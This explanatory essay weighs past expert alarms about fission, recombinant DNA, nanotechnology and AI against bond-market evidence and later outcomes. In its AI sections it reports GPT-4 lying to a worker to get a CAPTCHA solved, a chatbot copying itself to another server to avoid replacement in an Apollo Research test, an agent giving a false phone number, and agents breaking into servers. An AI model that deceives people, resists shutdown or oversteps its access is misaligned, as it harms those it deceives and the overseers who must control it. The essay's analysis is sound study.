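| The economy will grow half a percentage point faster | 4.03% |
| Growth is harder to predict | Below 3% |

The growth figure assumes a common value of 2 for how quickly extra money loses its appeal as people get richer. A rise of about one percentage point in the yield would not by itself show whether investors had become fearful or optimistic. If uncertainty also increased, the yield might not move at all.

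Andrews and Farboodi looked at 15 model releases by major AI companies in 2023 and 2024, and compared bond yields 15 trading days before each release with yields 15 trading days after it. For most of the bonds they examined, the median change was a fall of more than a tenth of a percentage point, which is a large move for one of the world's busiest markets.

*Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, tested whether this was chance by picking random sets of dates 5,000 times and checking how often they produced a result as extreme. For 30-year Treasury bonds, this happened about 2.5% of the time, which would normally count as significant. When the test covered only five days either side of each release, the figure was about 12%, too high to count as significant.

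Yields moved by ordinary amounts around releases but tended to move in the same direction. This surprised the two economists, who had expected larger moves than usual, in either direction, as investors absorbed good or bad news about AI. They found that central bank meetings, inflation and jobs reports, bond auctions and technology companies' earnings did not explain the pattern. They could not rule out some other cause, and 15 events is a small sample.

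Taken at face value, the falling yields mean that investors came to expect slower growth, thought doom or bliss less likely, or became more uncertain. Andrews and Farboodi tried to rule out uncertainty as the explanation by comparing bonds of different lengths. Doubts about the growth rate compound over time, so they should change yields more for distant years than for near ones. The drop was roughly even across the years, which suggested that investors expected slower growth or thought doom or bliss less likely. If doom or bliss explained the whole drop, they estimated, the average release had lowered the annual chance investors gave to those outcomes by about 0.2 percentage points. Their estimate two months earlier was 0.13 points, so the exact figure isn't very reliable.

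These results don't fit well with the idea that each new model made bond investors more afraid of extinction, because growing fear would have pushed yields up if nothing else had changed. But fear could have increased while hopes for growth fell by more, since yields show only the net effect. Investors may also have been impressed by the technology but gloomy about what it would do to the economy. Some predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus of when AI would reach particular abilities moved earlier around the same releases.

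A model release is also different from a warning. To measure the effect of warnings, a researcher would have to list the dates on which prominent people raised an alarm, without first looking at what markets did, and then compare those days with ordinary ones. Neither Campos-Martins nor Andrews and Farboodi did this. September 2026 would be difficult to include because Amodei's essay, the Security Council meeting, OpenAI's disclosures, its second pause and the shelving of its model all came within three weeks of Coxon's post, and a researcher could hardly separate their effects. Anthropic's shares weren't trading on any exchange at the time, so there is no daily price from which to measure its own investors' reaction.

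## What followed earlier alarms about other technologies

Alarms about older technologies, unlike those about AI, have had time to come true or fail. Some writers think that record is reason enough to doubt the current warnings. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes fear of AI as the latest in a line of popular predictions that civilisation would be ruined, after nuclear war, toxic pollution, overpopulation and global warming. The economist Miron, in *Will AI Destroy the World?*, sees a "consistent" pattern in which people who predict catastrophe overestimate the harm and underestimate how well societies adapt.

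Both arguments treat different claims as one. Nuclear war has not destroyed civilisation, but nuclear weapons work. Three of Miron's examples are people who expected too little of a technology, so their mistakes are a reason to distrust sceptics rather than people who raise alarms. Clifford Stoll called the internet overhyped "baloney" in 1995, Paul Krugman said in 1998 that it would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine, and Steve Ballmer dismissed the iPhone in 2007.

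Nuclear fission, recombinant DNA and molecular nanotechnology make a better comparison, because in each case people who knew the technology well gave the warning.

### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1945

The physicist Leo Szilard warned of atomic explosives twice, the first time years before there was evidence that they could be made. After fleeing Nazi Germany for England in 1933, he realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever one neutron struck it, the reaction could spread through the material and release enormous energy. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) describes how Britain's leading physicists responded coolly, because they thought his chain reaction unworkable and suspected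 that he wanted to make money from the patent. They were right that the mechanisms he was then considering would not work.

Early doubts about atomic energy were reasonable. In 1932 physicists at Ernest Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge split lithium atoms with a beam of protons, and the press looked forward to the end of manual labour. Each split released a lot of energy, but so few protons hit their targets that the machine used far more than it produced. The next year Rutherford said that anyone who expected to use atomic energy with the means then available was "talking moonshine" (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, *Nuclear Fission*, 1986).

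At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium. If the splitting atoms released more neutrons, Szilard's chain reaction would be possible. In March 1939, a team in Paris and two groups at Columbia University in New York found that uranium released about two neutrons for each one it absorbed. Szilard later wrote that on the night of his experiment he had little doubt that the world was "headed for grief", according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*.

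Leo Szilard wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing results that bore on a nuclear chain reaction. His colleague Enrico Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!" In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard explained that both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

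Szilard and a few other refugees proposed that physicists send papers to journals to establish who had been first, that the journals delay printing them, and that laboratories in friendly countries exchange manuscripts privately. Fermi reluctantly agreed, and Niels Bohr, two leading British physicists and the editor of the Physical Review also agreed. But the Paris team, under Frédéric Joliot, refused. Joliot believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep the pact. He also needed credit for his discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, which he thought was much closer than a bomb. On 22 April his team published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and scientists in Britain and Germany reported it to their governments.

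Szilard stood to gain from being believed. He was raising money for experiments, and in 1939 he applied for another patent, covering both a power source and an explosive. But he also made a sacrifice in February 1940, when he finished a paper showing that a reactor would probably work and asked the Physical Review not to print it. Like Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, that sacrifice is better evidence that Szilard was sincere than that he was right.

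The press had picked up the story at once. Fission was on the front page of Washington's Evening Star on 28 January 1939, and the Associated Press, the New York Times and Newsweek soon followed. In May the New York Times writer William Laurence claimed that a tiny amount of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, would blow a hole 100 miles across. He was right that an explosion was possible but vastly overestimated its size. The Hiroshima bomb flattened most buildings within about a mile.

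Press coverage of fission thinned after war broke out in September 1939. By the middle of 1940, the physicist Gregory Breit had persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. The public therefore heard less about fission just as the prospects for a bomb improved. That spring, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had calculated in England that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235. Physicists had previously thought it would take tons of uranium.

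In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, looked through foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He had a personal reason to find the silence strange, because in 1940 the Physical Review had published his and Konstantin Petrzhak's discovery that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. JF Ptak Science Books notes that the paper dropped out of public view, though hundreds of nuclear physicists should have been interested.

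Flerov's inference was right, but his evidence was not conclusive, since countries at war were withholding anything that might have military use. Still, physicists had rushed to publish on fission in 1939, so their sudden silence was better evidence than another alarming article would have been.

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. In April 1939 Niels Bohr had dismissed the idea of an atomic bomb because separating enough uranium-235 would "take the entire efforts of a country". His estimate of the work was not far off, as the American bomb project cost two billion dollars.

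### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences published a letter calling for a pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. The following February, researchers from around the world met for four days at Asilomar in California to decide whether the pause should end. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, presented the results.

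The biologists who gave this warning already had a working technique, but they had no example of the harm they feared, such as an infectious bacterium with dangerous new genes escaping from a laboratory. In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the participants wrote that "nothing is known" about whether bacteria carrying DNA from more complex organisms could infect animals or people. They gave this ignorance as their reason for caution, and added that many of the hazards might prove smaller or less likely than they suspected.

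They agreed that most of the work should resume with safeguards matched to the estimated risk. Experiments in the lowest of four risk classes needed little more than laboratory coats, a ban on eating, drinking and smoking, and prompt disinfection of anything contaminated. The most dangerous experiments they allowed required airlocks, filtered air and showers on the way out. For riskier work, scientists would use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The participants wanted to postpone a few kinds of experiment, including copying genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous germs.

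The pause delayed the work of the scientists who raised the alarm, and they had no product to promote. They may have gained some influence over rules that politicians would otherwise have written. The Asilomar guidelines became the model for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. Reporters attended the meeting, and in 1976 the dispute became national news when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on experiments at Harvard.

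Ten years after Asilomar, people with diabetes were injecting human insulin made by engineered bacteria, and the feared epidemics had not happened. The precautions may have helped. But the NIH began relaxing its rules in the late 1970s while many more laboratories took up the technique, and there was still no disaster. Many of the hazards were probably small to begin with. This reasoning does not extend to the most dangerous experiments, because those stayed under tight control.

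### Molecular nanotechnology, 1986 to 2004

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that would build products atom by atom. He also described how such machines might copy themselves out of control and consume the living world, a scenario people came to call "grey goo". The technical book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes it as perhaps the earliest and best-known danger associated with the technology. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) explained that he had included a worst case because he feared readers would be too taken with the benefits to think about the risks.

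Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took up the warning in a 20,000-word essay in Wired magazine, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Markoff (2000) presented him as an unlikely prophet who was "breaking ranks" with an optimistic industry. Joy had stopped worrying about nanotechnology after physicists persuaded him that it might not work. He began worrying again after a colleague told him in 1999 that electronic circuits made from single molecules had become practical. He now thought the breakthrough that would make self-replicating machines possible was quite likely to come within 20 years.

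Progress in molecular electronics changed Joy's mind, but a circuit made of molecules cannot build another circuit. Nobody had made a machine that copied itself from raw materials at the molecular scale, or shown how to make one.

Joy had little to gain, since Sun sold computers, and he wrote that "there is no profit in publicizing the dangers". Drexler had more to gain, with a book to sell and an institute devoted to the technology, but by his own account the alarm hurt him. Researchers in other fields that used the word "nanotechnology" wanted to distance themselves from grey goo, and he complained that this led them to deny his original ideas.

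Nanotechnology received a second wave of press in 2003, when Prince Charles asked questions about it, according to the Green Liberal Democrats' *Will grey goo take over the world?* That year the astronomer Martin Rees wrote that grey goo would not break any known physical law. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reports that many experts at a nanotechnology workshop disagreed and thought self-replicating "nanorobots" were probably physically impossible. Some wanted more research on the health effects of nanotubes and other tiny particles, which already existed.

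In August 2004 Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* called visions of grey goo "probably wide of the mark". Two months earlier Drexler himself had called the scenario an "obsolete distraction". He still thought it was physically possible. But he and Chris Phoenix had concluded that small factories that did not copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody had a reason to do the hard engineering a runaway replicator would need. He worried more about deliberate misuse of the technology, such as making weapons. Joy's 20-year period ended in 2020 without the machines he had feared.

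### What separates the three cases

| | Nuclear fission | Recombinant DNA | Molecular nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who warned | Szilard and other refugee physicists, 1939 | Biologists who used the technique, 1974–75 | Drexler, 1986; Joy, 2000 |
| What already worked | Splitting uranium, which released neutrons | Joining DNA from different organisms | By 2000, simple molecular electronics |
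| What nobody had shown | A chain reaction or a bomb | That an altered organism could cause an epidemic | A tiny machine that could copy itself |
| What the warners stood to gain | Research money, perhaps patent income | Influence over the rules | Drexler: readers and support; Joy: little |
| Press | Heavy in early 1939, thin by the end of the year | Heavy by 1976 | Heavy in 2000 and 2003 |
| Ten years later | Atomic bombs | Engineered insulin, no epidemic | No self-replicating machines |

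All three alarms got heavy press coverage at some point, and the main warners all had technical knowledge. There is also no good reason to think any of them was pretending, so these factors don't distinguish the cases.

Demonstrated results are a better guide to whether an alarm reflects real capability. When the alarms were raised, physicists and biologists had effects that anyone with the right equipment could repeat, but nanotechnologists did not. In January 1939, a demonstration changed Robert Oppenheimer's mind about fission. When he first heard about it, he "proved" that it was impossible, Badash and colleagues write. A few hours later, he saw the electrical pulses from splitting uranium on a colleague's screen. Within minutes he suggested that fission should also release neutrons, and he was soon talking about bombs.

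But showing that a technology works gives little evidence about whether it will cause a catastrophe. Recombinant DNA was the most fully demonstrated of the three technologies when people became alarmed about it, and it did the least harm compared with what they feared.

How much a demonstration supports a warning also depends on which step toward the feared outcome it shows. The Cambridge physicists released energy from lithium atoms in 1932, but this led to no power station or bomb because every reaction needed another proton from the machine. Uranium was different because it released neutrons that could keep the reaction going. Similarly, an AI system that breaks into well-defended computers has demonstrated the important step in a warning about hacking, but only one of many steps in a warning about human extinction.

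The lack of a demonstration is much weaker evidence against a technology than a demonstration is for it. In 1935 Szilard had no more to show than Drexler had in 1986. A reader who believed only in demonstrated capabilities would have dismissed both men, yet an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima ten years after Szilard's warning. The 1939 demonstration deserved a high likelihood ratio, because physicists would have been very unlikely to find those neutrons if a chain reaction were impossible. But the ratio for having no demonstration in 1935 should have been only a little below 1, since even technologies that eventually work usually have nothing to show ten years earlier.

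AI warnings are so contentious because some come from people whose companies sell AI. The cases of fission, recombinant DNA and nanotechnology also lack this conflict of interest, since none of the people who gave those warnings worked for a company selling the technology. Thomas Edison had a business to protect when he campaigned against alternating current in the 1880s, but his rivals sold it, so he gained by frightening customers away. Alternating current was still powerful and could kill people, even though Edison had a commercial motive for saying so.

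### Why such a list gives no base rate

Two of the three alarms concerned a capability that turned out to be real, but that doesn't mean two-thirds of all expert alarms do, because alarms that prove correct are more likely to be remembered. People remember Szilard's campaign because the bomb worked, and if uranium had released too few neutrons for a chain reaction, his telegrams to Paris would interest only specialists.

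Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts have raised 100 alarms about new technologies, and 30 concerned a real capability. A historian of great events might write about 20 of those 30 and only 5 of the other 70. A collector of embarrassing predictions might write about 2 of the 30 and 38 of the 70.

| | Real | Not real | Share that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 30 | 70 | 30% |
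| The historian's list | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| The collector's list | 2 | 38 | 5% |

Neither of them has recorded anything false, but each list gives a badly wrong answer.

The best-known collection of past alarm is probably the Pessimists Archive, which gathers old newspaper clippings. The investor Marc Andreessen cited it in an essay arguing that AI will save the world, and said it made the pattern of moral panics "vividly clear". The computer scientist Andrew Ng praised it for documenting alarm over beneficial inventions such as electricity, bicycles, elevators and radio. An archive of beneficial inventions would probably leave out harmful ones such as the atomic bomb. But every invention Ng named worked, and most of them changed daily life. If the clippings show anything about capability, they show that people get alarmed about technologies that are real. Even that conclusion is shaky, because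 such an archive would also tend to leave out scares about inventions that never worked and have been forgotten.

Important technologies that frightened nobody at first are also missing. When Bell Labs demonstrated the transistor in 1948, the New York Times gave it a few paragraphs in a column of radio news. A reader needs such cases to work out a likelihood ratio, which depends on how often a real technology arrives without alarm, though they would not affect the base rate of true alarms.

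The answer also depends on when someone counts the alarms. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might be waiting for a detonator. Scientists and novelists repeated versions of this warning for the next 35 years, and nothing happened. Someone who listed the atomic alarms in the summer of 1938 would have found a long series of failures and might well have expected it to continue, but chemists in Berlin split uranium that December.

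Precautions make it even harder to judge whether earlier alarms were justified. Programmers spent years fixing the "millennium bug" in software that stored only the last two digits of the year, and when 1 January 2000 passed quietly, many people decided that the danger had never existed. Szilard's warning about fission is similarly hard to judge if the test is what he feared most, a German bomb. Germany never built one, so a strict scorer could call his warning a false alarm.

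But secrecy may be part of the reason. In 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Under pressure from Szilard and the head of their group, they kept their measurement secret. German scientists measured the absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

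We can learn little from the failure of every past warning of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. This doesn't excuse failed predictions about what a technology would be able to do.

### Attempts to build a better list

The Center for Data Innovation's *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023) proposes that fear of a new technology follows a four-stage cycle. In the last stage, the apocalypse never arrives, people ridicule the old fears, and the alarmists move on to something newer. The report uses Joy's essay as an example because Wired ran a calmer sequel eight years later, "Why the Future Still Needs Us a While Longer". The cycle fits Joy's essay well enough, but it always ends the same way, so a case like fission can never count as evidence against it.

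Someone who took AI risk seriously grew tired of such arguments and proposed a proper dataset of past claims that a new technology would cause catastrophe. For each claim, it would record whether several people working on the technology thought it was dangerous, whether those giving the warning were also building it, and whether the claim could have withstood serious criticism at the time. The proposer asked around, found no such dataset, and thought it worth paying researchers up to $20,000 to produce one within about two months.

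These would be useful things to know, but the question about criticism is hard to answer fairly. Bohr and Fermi examined Szilard's case in the spring of 1939 and thought a bomb was unlikely, but a researcher who knows about Hiroshima will find it easy to say the case was strong. The proposer also expected the results to make AI warnings look better than earlier panics, so someone without that hope should choose the cases.

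There have been several partial attempts to record what followed earlier alarms. AI Impacts lists "warning signs" from the history of other technologies, meaning events that activists used to argue that a technology was dangerous and that led to new policies. The list is useful for studying how policy changes, but it leaves out alarms that everyone ignored, whether or not they were right.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, found 88 cases in the literature that had been described as regulatory false positives, in which governments regulated a health or environmental risk that was minor or did not exist. They accepted only four. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count but objected to the criteria, arguing that they labelled many highly uncertain risks "real"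 without evidence that anyone had come to harm.

Hansen and colleagues started with cases that critics had already picked out as false alarms, so even if they classified every case correctly, their result would not mean that 95% of alarms are true. By contrast, most of the European Environment Agency's case studies concern early warnings that nobody acted on, as Hansen and Tickner acknowledge in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

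Edward Lawless assembled more than 40 case studies of public warnings about alleged hazards from 1947 to 1973. He chose them before much of the later evidence was in, so he had less opportunity to favour one outcome than someone choosing in hindsight. Decades later, a research project revisited the cases to see which warnings had proved valid and whether those had looked different from the false ones at the start. But all the cases had already become public controversies, so the collection leaves out quiet warnings and technologies that nobody warned about. It also records harm rather than capability. To learn how often alarm accompanies real capability, researchers would have to record what each technology could do when the warning was made, then check again ten years later.

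## What followed earlier alarms about AI

People still cite four alarms about AI from 2019 to 2023. Those who raised them recorded their claims and reasons, and outsiders have since used the same systems or much stronger ones, so readers can now check most of the claims about capability. Because the four cases are famous, they are no better for estimating a base rate than fission and grey goo were, but they do show how a warning about AI can go wrong.

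### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could write a page or more of coherent prose. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four malicious uses OpenAI could imagine for such models: writing misleading news, impersonating people online, filling social media with abusive or fake posts, and producing spam and phishing messages. Because of these concerns, OpenAI released only a much smaller version.

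The evidence was mostly sample texts, which the researchers acknowledged picking by hand. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, GPT-2 wrote something reasonable about half the time. It did worse on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water. The researchers had also adapted it to write Amazon reviews with a chosen star rating, the closest they came to demonstrating misuse. They described no experiment testing whether GPT-2 would make a phishing campaign cheaper or more successful.

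According to Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, many academics who worked on language complained that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get media hype. This was an early form of the argument that alarm about AI is advertising, four years before the open letters of 2023.

In May OpenAI switched to a "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time and watching how people used each. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the text from the three larger versions. In the table, parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.

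| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI released the full model that November, partly because readers found its text only slightly more credible than the previous version's. The company had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". But its partners had found that the model could deceive people. In an earlier Cornell study, which OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies also showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy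 and jihadism.

The lack of evidence of misuse was reassuring but not conclusive, because machine-written text is hard to spot. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of GPT-2's output. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-2 wrote 10,000 of a million posts, and that the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of the human-written ones. It would flag 9,500 posts correctly and 49,500 wrongly, so people would have written about five in six of the flagged posts. OpenAI thought a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, and admitted that it could not be aware of every threat.

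Two people who were at OpenAI in 2019 have since reassessed the fear of releasing GPT-2. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote that it was "obviously in retrospect" a "misplaced worry". Jack Clark wrote the GPT-2 announcement with six colleagues, including Anthropic's future chief executive Dario Amodei. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) wrote that every misuse they listed had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and that the effects had so far been less significant than they expected. He wrote that the most disruptive use, which they had not listed, was churning out low-grade content for money.

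Clark explains the delay by saying that he and his colleagues had asked what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the model. Very few organisations have OpenAI's skills, and misuse spread only when products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy for anyone to use. An alarm can therefore be right about what a system makes possible but years off about when the harm will come, because the harm also depends on who will make the effort to use the system.

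The two verdicts are compatible because Altman was writing about one model, which did little harm, and Clark about a type of technology, which later did some. The academics who called GPT-2 nothing special were only partly right. OpenAI had suggested in its announcement that performance would improve further with more computing power and data, and scaling up the same approach led to GPT-3 and then, with further training, to ChatGPT and Claude. That suggestion has held up better than anything else in the announcement, including the list of misuses.

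### Whether a rehearsal counts as an alarm

OpenAI's defenders had a reason for withholding the full version of GPT-2 that applied even if the model was harmless. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said that if researchers ever build AI that matches people at every kind of task, they will need many examples of how to handle high-stakes research. None existed, he said, so OpenAI was creating one. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* also defended the decision with more powerful AI in mind.

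OpenAI had already given this explanation in February, when it announced the decision. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. Altman's word "misplaced" is therefore a little harsh, because the model turning out to be safe doesn't show that it was foolish to be cautious before anyone knew that.

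Other researchers doubted that the staged release of GPT-2 was worth much. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated the model. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate who had recreated it himself, argued that withholding it hindered work on countermeasures more than it prevented copying, since models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting the text they generated. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release achieved little in this case but might set a useful precedent. Clark came to suspect that it had backfired, because people made copies partly to prove OpenAI wrong. By his rough estimate, the cost of training such a model fell from at most $100,000 in 2019 to about $500 in 2024, so nobody could have kept the technology scarce for long.

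Altman says the episode led OpenAI to adopt "iterative deployment", its policy of releasing successive models and learning from what happens. He has an interest in drawing that lesson because it supports what his company already does, and he published it in the same month that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview.

If OpenAI withheld GPT-2 to practice for more dangerous models, its decision was weak evidence that GPT-2 itself was dangerous. Such practice is worth doing even with a harmless model. Readers who took the decision as proof of extraordinary danger overlooked this, as did those who took GPT-2's harmlessness as proof of a stunt.

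### LaMDA, 2022

In June 2022 the Washington Post published a much stranger claim about an AI system than OpenAI's. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had been testing LaMDA, the company's unreleased chatbot system, for discriminatory language and had come to believe that it was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences. Tiku (2022), in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, reported that Lemoine had sent 200 colleagues a message with the subject "LaMDA is sentient" and that nobody had replied.

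Lemoine's evidence was a conversation with LaMDA. In *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, the memo he gave Google's executives, Lemoine (2022) was more careful than in his email and conceded that the question could not yet be answered definitively. The interview that followed was not a neutral test, because near the start he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know that it was sentient. He asked whether this was true, and it agreed. In a published version, Lemoine disclosed that he and a collaborator had combined several chats into one and edited some of their own questions, but never LaMDA's answers.

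Some of LaMDA's answers were made up, which should have made Lemoine doubt what it said about its feelings. It said that it enjoyed spending time with friends and family, and Lemoine himself pointed out that it often described things it could not have done, such as being in a classroom. When he asked how he could know its feelings were real, it told him to look in its code for the variables that recorded them. He replied that its code was mostly a huge network of numbers, and that nobody knew how to find feelings in it.

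A Google spokeswoman, quoted by the philosophers Curtis and Savulescu, said that LaMDA tended to go along with leading questions. Tiku's trial supports this. When she asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said that she had never treated it like a person, so it thought she wanted a robot. On his account, LaMDA was sentient if it said yes and being polite if it said no, so neither answer could count against his claim. He told Tiku that he had reached his conclusion as a priest and then tried to design experiments to prove it.

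Lemoine also made testable claims about LaMDA's ability. His memo called it possibly the most intelligent artefact ever made, and he told Tiku that it had good ideas about unifying quantum theory with general relativity. The nearest thing to a test in her article is her request for bold ideas on climate change. LaMDA suggested public transport, eating less meat, buying food in bulk, and reusable bags.

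AI researchers broadly agreed that Lemoine was wrong, according to Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*. Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and later fired him. He therefore suffered more for his warning than OpenAI did for withholding GPT-2, and his evidence was much worse. The advertising argument explains very little about this case, because he also had no product launch to promote, and Google denied the claim even though it might have gained from the mystique.

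The later record doesn't settle whether LaMDA had feelings, because there is still no agreed test for sentience in a machine. It does show that Lemoine had met a chatbot fluent enough to convince an engineer who knew how it worked, five months before the public got ChatGPT. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, read a shortened version of his memo and saw a computer program. She worried that the illusion of a mind would affect more and more people. Many other people have since become convinced that chatbots are conscious, according to a later caption to *Google's AI chatbot* (Prater, 2022). Later events supported Mitchell's warning but not Lemoine's, though hers got far less attention.

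### GPT-4 and the puzzle it could not solve, 2023

Harari retold the story of GPT-4 tricking a worker into solving a CAPTCHA, or bot-blocking puzzle, to show that AI was already "able to manipulate people". To fill in what OpenAI's account had left out, Quanta Magazine turned to transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, the organisation that ran the test. They show a division of labour:

| Part of the task | Where it came from |
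|---|---|
| The idea of hiring someone on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs | The testers' instructions |
| The TaskRabbit account, a credit card and the name "Mary Brown" | The testers |
| Contact with the worker | The testers, on GPT-4's behalf |
| A reminder, halfway through, that the worker could solve the puzzle | The testers |
| The excuse about poor eyesight | GPT-4 |

Quanta's debunking also misdescribed how people had guided the model, and Quanta corrected the article in April 2026.

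It was wrong to claim that GPT-4 thought up a scheme and carried it out, but right to claim that it could tell a useful lie, and the lie worked on a real person. Quanta plays this down by explaining that the internet is full of complaints about how hard CAPTCHAs are for people with poor sight, which made the excuse statistically likely. That may be how GPT-4 arrived at it, but the worker was still deceived.

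The omission matters a lot if the concern is that an AI system will start deceiving people on its own initiative, because the testers' prompts remove most of the evidence for that. It matters very little for fraud, since a fraudster would supply the account, the credit card and the plan, just as the testers did.

Two years later, another account left out the same kind of detail. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told an audience in London that a chatbot facing replacement had copied itself to another server. Transcripts from the testers, Apollo Research, show that they had told the chatbot to pursue its goal "at all cost" and given it an email explaining both the planned shutdown and how it might copy itself. When Quanta asked about this, Hinton said he had relied on a paragraph in an Anthropic system card. He instead argued in general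 terms that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself intermediate goals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people give it.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that people don't behave like that. Someone fetching a coffee does not first accumulate resources and make sure nobody can stop them. Whoever is right, Hinton's argument does not depend on the test. He had presented the story as something that had "already happened", but he used it more to illustrate a view he held on other grounds.

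Later systems have needed much less help than GPT-4 did. The agent that published an app in Apple's App Store in 2026 needed help only once, and it gave a false phone number without being told to. The 2023 story was still wrong about GPT-4, but someone who believed it would have had a fairly good idea of what later systems would be able to do.

### The open letters of 2023

The signers of the open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause on building systems more powerful than GPT-4. Serazio quotes their warnings of "profound risks to society and humanity" and an "out-of-control" race. In late May, more than 350 people signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* lists Hinton, Sam Altman and Microsoft's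 chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, among the signers.

The signers of the letter calling for a pause assumed that companies could soon build systems well beyond GPT-4, and companies did. By 2026, AI agents had broken into another company's servers, and models had helped find weaknesses in encryption that people rely on. The signers deserve only limited credit for this, because the companies were openly trying to build stronger systems. But people who dismissed the letter because they thought the technology was about to stall were wrong.

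Serazio makes a sharper criticism by opening his essay with a rogue model, worried researchers and a call for a moratorium, then revealing that he is describing 2023 rather than 2026. The resemblance is real and should make readers suspicious of the language. If people use the same words about a model that needed reminders of its task and about agents that break into servers, readers can learn little from those words about which kind of system exists. But the tests and incident reports from the two years look very different.

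The extinction statement is harder to assess because it makes no claim about any existing system. It gives no date, probability or explanation of how extinction would happen, so people who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it. This vagueness helped Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, show that worry extended well beyond "a handful of doomers", but it also makes the statement almost impossible to refute.

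Hendrycks compared the moment to the atomic scientists' warnings about the technology they had created, and quoted Robert Oppenheimer's remark that "the world would not be the same". Oppenheimer was recalling the first test of an atomic bomb, but the signers of the 2023 statement had no comparable demonstration of the danger they named. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called the statement "a form of bluffing", though he told PopSci that most of the signers meant well. His charge now looks wrong about what AI would be able to do, but neither the charge nor the statement has been tested on the risk of extinction.

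### Which alarms were early, exaggerated or untestable

| Alarm | Claim | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Language models can mass-produce deceptive text | Early: the misuse came mostly with later models |
| LaMDA | A chatbot has feelings | No agreed test, and the evidence offered was poor |
| GPT-4 | A model schemed on its own to deceive a worker | Exaggerated, though the lie was real |
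| Pause letter | Systems more powerful than GPT-4 would soon follow | Right, though not a difficult prediction |
| Extinction statement | AI could cause human extinction | Unsettled |

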